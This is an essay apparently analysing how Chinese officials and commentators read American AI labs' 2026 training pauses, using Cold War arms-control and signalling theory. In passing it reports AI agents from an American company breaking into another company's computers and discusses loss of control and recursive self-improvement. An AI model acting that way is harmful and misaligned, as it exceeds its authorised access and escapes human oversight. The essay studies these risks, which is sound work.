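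Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require cooperation with China, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models in the meantime.

The Chinese critics inferred Amodei's motive from who would benefit, which is weak evidence that he was insincere. Someone who feared both an AI catastrophe and a Chinese lead could have written the same essay. He also had his company make a small sacrifice without waiting for China to agree to anything.

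But people in Washington told Qian, who works outside the Chinese state, that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If she is right, the condition for slowing down may never be met, and a Chinese official would be justified in giving the promise little weight.

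Anthropic's reputation in China made matters worse. An analysis from Fudan University cites an article the company published in May 2026 calling for measures to slow Chinese AI. The same suspicion appears in its account of an American concession. Washington had begun to approve some chip sales to China selectively, which the analysis describes as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China steady computing power, rather than a sign of broader softening. That reading may well be right. Still, if Chinese analysts give so little credit for chips that China actually receives, they are unlikely to give much credit for restraint in a training run they cannot see.

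### What Gao Wen said in Hong Kong

By December Anthropic could cite an actual delay, and Altman had written that OpenAI's slowdown came "at a real competitive cost". Two days after both men published their essays, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion on 3 December, and two other outlets relayed its report.

Gao Wen told the forum that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Faisal's fuller version of the remark adds that China should not hinder AI development "simply because of one concern or another". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, so he advises the leadership but is not part of it.

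In these reports, Gao says China has its own reasons to keep developing, whether or not the Americans are sincere. He does not discuss American motives or call the delay a trick or a sign of decline. His remarks are the best evidence in the Chinese record for the irrelevance reading. They may also be more discouraging for Americans than the accusations in Global Times, because an American company could try to answer a charge of bad faith with a longer delay or outside inspectors, but neither would change Gao's priorities.

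Gao made one exception, for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He thought those should be restricted. Amodei's second essay proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The two proposals overlap, although Gao wanted to restrict particular systems and Amodei wanted to slow a process.

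Gong Ke objected to letting powerful people with vested interests decide how fast AI should advance, and wanted evidence and the market to decide instead. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has both strict safety rules and innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Amodei's principles for legislation similarly include public reporting of serious incidents.

The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more worried. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If so, waiting for evidence before slowing down, as Gong proposed, could be too late. Xue belongs to a group of prominent scholars who set up their own AI safety institute, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined for the Carnegie Endowment. The institute's exact relationship to the government is unclear, so his caution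 is hard to treat as either official policy or dissent.

### China's own warnings

On the day that China Daily accused the American executives of protecting their lead, Chinese regulators published a warning much like the executives' own. It appeared in the updated AI safety governance framework of 14 September, issued by an official standards-setting body working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and called for vigilance about the possibility that its speed and direction could exceed "human anticipation and control".

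The framework can hardly have been a reply to Amodei's essay, which was two days old. Its drafters presumably came to a similar worry on their own or by following the same research. At least some Chinese officials took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to put it in a national document. This counts against the claim in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence". The blogger could reply that a standards body does not decide how many chips China buys or builds, and that Chinese strategy still seems to tolerate being a year or two behind.

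Senior leaders had given similar warnings. In June Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the world faced increasingly prominent risks of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). In a July speech, Xi Jinping called AI a driver of shared prosperity and common security, according to a press release from the Hong Kong government's technology bureau (ITIB, 2026). The change among top leaders seems fairly recent. After the World Internet Conference of November 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China judged that experts, not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

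Chinese officials could share Amodei's fear and still reject his proposal, because they were disputing who should slow down and who should write the rules. The hostile reaction to his essay is therefore a poor guide to whether they think AI is dangerous.

### The dialogue with Washington

Meanwhile, the two governments were negotiating about the same risks. On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with an "incident line" for warning each other when something went wrong. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree first on the main dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable agents and hackers not working for any state. Trump and Xi confirmed the channel at their summit a few days later. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*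 (2026).

Public progress was slow after that. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

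Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The new American rule on remote access to chips was three days old, and China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries had opposed it. Xi nevertheless told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which also reports Xi's position.

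Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test relations further.

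By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue had started work. Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, although Bessent had said in September that officials would meet there. In Hong Kong, Gong Ke was still urging the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

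Beijing's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it saw American goodwill. China would gain from early warning of a runaway American agent even if it considered Washington wholly hostile, much as hostile governments have kept hotlines for nuclear accidents. But the talks count against the idea that Chinese leaders thought all American concern about AI was feigned, since they would have little reason to agree on procedures for accidents they did not expect.

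### Scholars who wanted cooperation, and the letter of 2023

Several Chinese scholars have argued for working with the United States on the gravest AI risks. In April 2025, for example, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for trust and cooperation between the two countries to "address the existential risks of AI". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence. The institute was looking for encouraging examples, so its collection cannot show how common these opinions are.

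Xiao Qian also appeared in Global Times in September 2026, where she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is a reason to doubt its motives. She evidently saw no conflict between wanting cooperation on existential risk and distrusting a company that asked for it. Tsinghua CISS, where she is deputy director, has published an argument that AI safety belongs in high-level talks between the two countries because no single country can manage the worst risks. China Daily reached the same conclusion in its hostile editorial and urged cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

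So Chinese experts disagree mainly about how far China should go to meet the danger. None of the scholars quoted here praised the American pauses as an act of goodwill. Xue Lan came closest to the Americans' reasoning, but his warning was about what companies can know about their models, and a person could accept it without trusting Anthropic.

At least one Chinese scientist responded more warmly to an earlier American appeal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. That July he spoke about AI and international security at the United Nations Security Council, and Global Times printed his argument.

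The letter is a helpful comparison because it called for everyone to pause and did not call for chip controls on China. A Chinese scientist could sign it without endorsing an American lead, which he could hardly have done with Amodei's essay. But one signature is weak evidence of the government's view, and the letter was easier to support because signing it required no sacrifice. None of the leading American laboratories paused in response, so Beijing had no act of restraint to interpret in 2023.

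### "The East is rising"

Chinese leaders describe relative power using the term *guoji liliang duibi*, the "international balance of forces", which is similar to the Soviet "correlation of forces". In October 2020 the Communist Party's proposals for the fourteenth five-year plan described this balance as undergoing profound adjustment, and Xi used the same words in his report to the 2022 party congress. Both texts mention the shift alongside a new scientific and technological revolution.

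"The East is rising and the West is declining" (*dong sheng xi jiang*) is a blunter version that seems more common in briefings and commentary than in formal party documents. Chen Yixin, a senior official in the party's law-enforcement apparatus, used it in January 2021 while briefing colleagues on a speech by Xi. It recalls Mao Zedong's claim in Moscow in November 1957, weeks after the launch of the first Soviet satellite, that the east wind was prevailing over the west wind.

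Official texts connect AI to national strength. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These documents all predate the American pauses, so they show that Chinese officials already had a framework for interpreting American restraint as a sign that the balance of power was changing, but not whether anyone in the leadership used it that way.

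In September 2026, talk of relative power came mostly from newspapers and their experts. Qi's article attributes the whole American debate to anxiety about China closing the gap, and cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 per cent better than the best Chinese ones. But Qian writes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that a shortage of advanced chips still holds China back. Qi's article also quotes JPMorgan as saying that the United States still leads in capability.

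The experts in Global Times described the United States as still ahead but unhappy with how close China had come, and did not suggest that American power was exhausted. Ma Jihua's explanation of the American motive starts from the same position: "When you are ahead and it gets harder to stay ahead".

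## Where the Soviet case fits Beijing and where it does not

In 1964 Moscow turned down an American proposal for a freeze on missile numbers that would have preserved a large American lead. By 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States, and it signed a freeze. China's position in AI in 2026 was closer to the Soviet position of 1964 than to that of 1972, so the détente years may be the wrong period to compare it with.

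ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. In a clip played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". An equal halt is a bad deal for a country in that position because it keeps the leader in front. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that a pause is workable for people who already have resources but not for people still building a career, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026).

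The American lead in AI makes it easier for Beijing to see American restraint as self-serving than it was for Brezhnev in 1972, but harder to see it as a sign of weakness. Soviet writers could explain American restraint by pointing to their own missiles, whereas Chinese writers would have to argue that a country that was still ahead was acting from weakness.

### Companies and their government

A Soviet official interpreting American restraint had to distinguish Congress from the president, but both were part of the government. In 2026, AI companies showed restraint that the government refused to require. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would end the country's edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

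A pause at OpenAI is weak evidence about the intentions of the people who control American export rules and armed forces, and weak evidence that Washington is inhibited. The Senate's vote on Angola showed Soviet officials that the president could not do what he wanted, but no company's pause has shown Beijing a similar limit on the president.

Chinese observers may not clearly separate American AI companies from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone who thinks this way has to explain why the companies asked for a slowdown and the state refused one. The experts in Qi's article dismissed the disagreement as superficial. Arbatov's institute had a better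 answer to a similar puzzle, because it distinguished realists from militarists and so recognized that Americans could want different things.

Companies may also not be trying to signal anything to Beijing. *Decoding Intentions*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that some signals are unintentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. When OpenAI's managers paused, they could have been thinking about customers, staff and regulators, and not about China at all.

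### What Beijing can see, and what comes attached

Satellites could photograph American missile silos, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to verify that the advanced systems it knows about are not dangerous to it, and that there are no others. The tools for checking known systems are still immature, and to rule out secret ones, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Nixon's biological weapons ban is therefore a closer precedent than the ABM Treaty, and many Soviet officials did not believe the ban was real.

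Some engineers want to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how states could use such hardware to assure each other that their AI work will not undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest relay an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop.

The conditions attached to American restraint have changed too. Congress's trade conditions came from critics of détente such as Senator Jackson, so Moscow could welcome SALT I and blame the trade law on different Americans. Amodei, by contrast, asked for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls in the same essay. Exame reported that he wrote his measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Carter's March 1977 offer, which demanded much larger cuts from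 the Soviet Union, is a closer parallel than the trade law.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach to China is disrupting progress toward a global framework for AI safety. But the chip controls began in 2022, long before these pauses, so Beijing would have had grounds for suspicion even if Amodei had left the controls out of his essay.

### Who runs the Chinese programme, and what both sides fear

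Chinese AI comes largely from companies that need customers, whereas Soviet design bureaus built missiles for a state that bought more than its armed forces had asked for. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Selena Xu said the Chinese were trying to make a profit, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). On the same programme, Matt Sheehan called it a misconception that Xi Jinping personally dictates AI policy.

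If they are right, a Chinese company may see a pause at OpenAI as little more than a chance to win customers. But Chinese companies also follow American models closely, much as Soviet designers followed American MIRVs. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs train on the output of American models (distillation), buy specialised datasets after the price has fallen, and adopt methods others have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. American restraint could therefore slow Chinese AI even if it changes no one's mind in Beijing.

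Some technical and policy leaders in both the United States and China worry that AI systems might escape human control, according to public statements compiled in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). China's safety framework of September 2026 contains a similar warning. Nixon and Brezhnev likewise shared a fear of nuclear war, and a paper hosted by Tsinghua CISS cites the hotlines and arms control of that period as a model for small, practical steps on AI.

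The main nuclear danger came from the other side's missiles, but a company can lose control of its own AI without a rival being involved. Even if America had wished China only harm, it would still have had reason to pause after an American company's AI agents broke into another company's computers. Fear of accidents therefore makes American restraint more likely, but also makes it weaker evidence of American intentions towards China.

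### Which kinds of restraint should persuade

Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that a trustworthy state can convince a suspicious one that it is trustworthy if trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Offensive realists, as described in Yoder and Haynes (2020), think states have to assume the worst about each other whatever signals they receive. Danilevich's colleagues on the General Staff planned roughly that way.

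In a simplified version of Kydd's idea, V is what a government gains by being trusted and c is what an act of restraint costs it. The act tells an observer which kind of government he faces if a benign one would do it and a hostile one would not:

c(benign) ≤ V(benign) and c(hostile) > V(hostile)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 4 to a benign America and 10 to a hostile one, which would use the time to build a dominating lead. A short pause would set either back by 1, so both would pause and Beijing could not tell which one it faced. A longer pause would not help, because the benign America would accept a loss of at most 4, and the hostile one would accept that loss too. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about losses that a state simply absorbs, since a state seeking dominance gains the most from keeping its rivals calm.

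Inspections could work better. If foreign inspectors watched the largest American training runs, an America with nothing to hide might lose 3 and one preparing to dominate might lose 12, so only the benign America would agree. The ABM Treaty was somewhat similar, at least if the defences it limited would have worked.

Amodei's proposal does badly on this test because it caps the slowdown at the size of the American lead, which removes the risk that would have given Beijing evidence of American intentions. The cap is sensible for anyone who fears Chinese dominance, but a hostile America would accept a capped slowdown just as readily.

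Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, for a commitment not to threaten other states' survival even after acquiring AI that could do so. They point to two further obstacles. American conduct today may be a poor guide to how the United States would act after such a shift in power, and the officials who make a promise may change their minds or leave office, as Nixon did. But they also think Beijing would not need to be certain of American intentions. It might only have to consider the threat too small to justify a war. One of their more speculative suggestions is for the United States to place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word.

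Even a well-designed signal can fail if the observer misreads it. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* argues that leaders usually think their peaceful intentions are obvious and so rarely check how other states see them. In 1907–08 Theodore Roosevelt played up a dispute with Japan to get British help, and British officials concluded that Washington, not Tokyo, needed the warning. Jervis also cited psychological findings that people are slow to change their image of others, even when given contrary evidence, and inferred that a state with a reputation for giving way cannot repair it with statements and symbolic acts. A reputation for hostility is probably just as hard to change. If so, a few pauses by AI companies had little chance of outweighing four years of chip controls in Beijing's view.

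The same problem would arise if China paused. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), Americans took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its conciliatory ones. Chinese leaders who expected that reaction would have less reason to reciprocate American restraint.

### Whether fear is the problem

Reassurance helps only if the two sides are competing mainly out of fear, as in a security dilemma, where states that would settle for safety frighten each other by arming. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubts that Soviet leaders would have settled for the world as it was. He quotes a memorandum, adopted by the Politburo in January 1967, in which Gromyko wrote that the Americans wanted to preserve the status quo and stop communism from spreading, "which is, of course, impossible". American restraint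 could not have persuaded Soviet leaders to accept a status quo they thought was bound to end.

The National Institute for Public Policy similarly argues that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that the technology race follows from this. By contrast, Tsinghua CISS finds many features of a security dilemma in the AI competition. Beijing's refusal to slow down does not show which view is right, because a leadership that wanted only safety and one that wanted to overtake the United States would both be reluctant to freeze an American lead.

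AI may be a hard case for reassurance even if fear is the main problem. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over offence, and also when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them, so a rival cannot tell its owner's intentions from the type of model.

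### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was equal to about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead. The United States as a whole gave up less than that, because only OpenAI paused, and it paused only some of its training. The table shows what each reading of the pause would involve.

| Reading | What Beijing would have to believe | What it would probably do next | What conduct would support the reading |
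|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | OpenAI accepted a loss it could have avoided, and Washington would not exploit a Chinese pause | Match the pause, for example by delaying a Chinese training run | A Chinese delay with no domestic cause, which ends if the Americans break their side |
| Weakness | OpenAI could not control its systems and had no choice, and other American labs would soon face the same problem | Move chips and money into catching up, and ask for more in talks | A push that starts soon after the pause, along with tougher demands |
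| Irrelevance | Two weeks is too short to matter, if anyone senior noticed it at all | Keep to existing plans | The same budgets and release dates whether or not American companies pause |
| Self-serving | The pause was for show, or would help to justify rules that bind China | Reject shared limits and make more of its own chips | A warmer response to a pause that came with inspections and without new chip controls |

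If Chinese companies carried on as before, this would count against the goodwill reading but would not decide between the other three. The shortage of chips makes Beijing's view harder to infer, because a Chinese government that did see weakness might be unable to speed up. Americans might also mistake a Chinese slowdown for reciprocity. If American companies held back new models for many months, Chinese models would probably improve more slowly because their makers had less to copy.

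The most useful test would be for American companies to pause for longer and let outsiders check, while Washington added no new chip controls. If Beijing then offered something in return, its complaints about American self-interest were probably sincere. If it still did nothing, the more likely explanation would be that American restraint is irrelevant to its decisions. Washington has not tried this. In November it restricted remote access to advanced chips two weeks before Anthropic announced its own delay.

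There is very little evidence of how anyone in China saw the August pause. When Ma Jihua said a few weeks later that no company would slow down, either he had not noticed the pause or he did not think two weeks counted. Both fit the irrelevance reading, although he saw the wider campaign as self-serving. Anthropic's delay should be harder to dismiss as weakness than OpenAI's, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

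### How large a lead is enough

The Straits Times reported that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world. He also argued that a large lead gives American companies the time they need to be careful, which is a reason to protect it first. Patell and Guest give another reason to worry about losing the lead. AI systems already help develop better ones, so a small lead could grow much larger.

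Qian replies that Washington may never recognise a sufficient lead, because Americans who fear losing it keep changing how they measure it. When Chinese models do worse on tests, these Americans point to China's engineers, electricity or data. She thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so labs in both countries begin training on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. She concludes that anxiety could turn "get ahead first" into a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

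The Cold War partly supports her argument, as the American scare over a "window of vulnerability" shows. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that fears of a rival's technological superiority can be overblown and costly, and cites nuclear competition as an example. But Western governments knew little about Biopreparat for some fifteen years, and someone who worries that China has a secret advantage can cite that case.

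American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to estimates by the think tank IFP reported in ChinaTalk. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so these figures could be well off. If they are roughly right, the current lead is large enough for the United States to slow down somewhat.

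Delaying releases is the option that best protects the American lead, but it would probably do the least to reassure Beijing. Labs would go on building more capable models in private, and Chinese officials would know less about those models. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack, because the trailing state might fear for its survival. A larger lead would also make American promises harder to believe, since the United States would have less to lose by breaking them.
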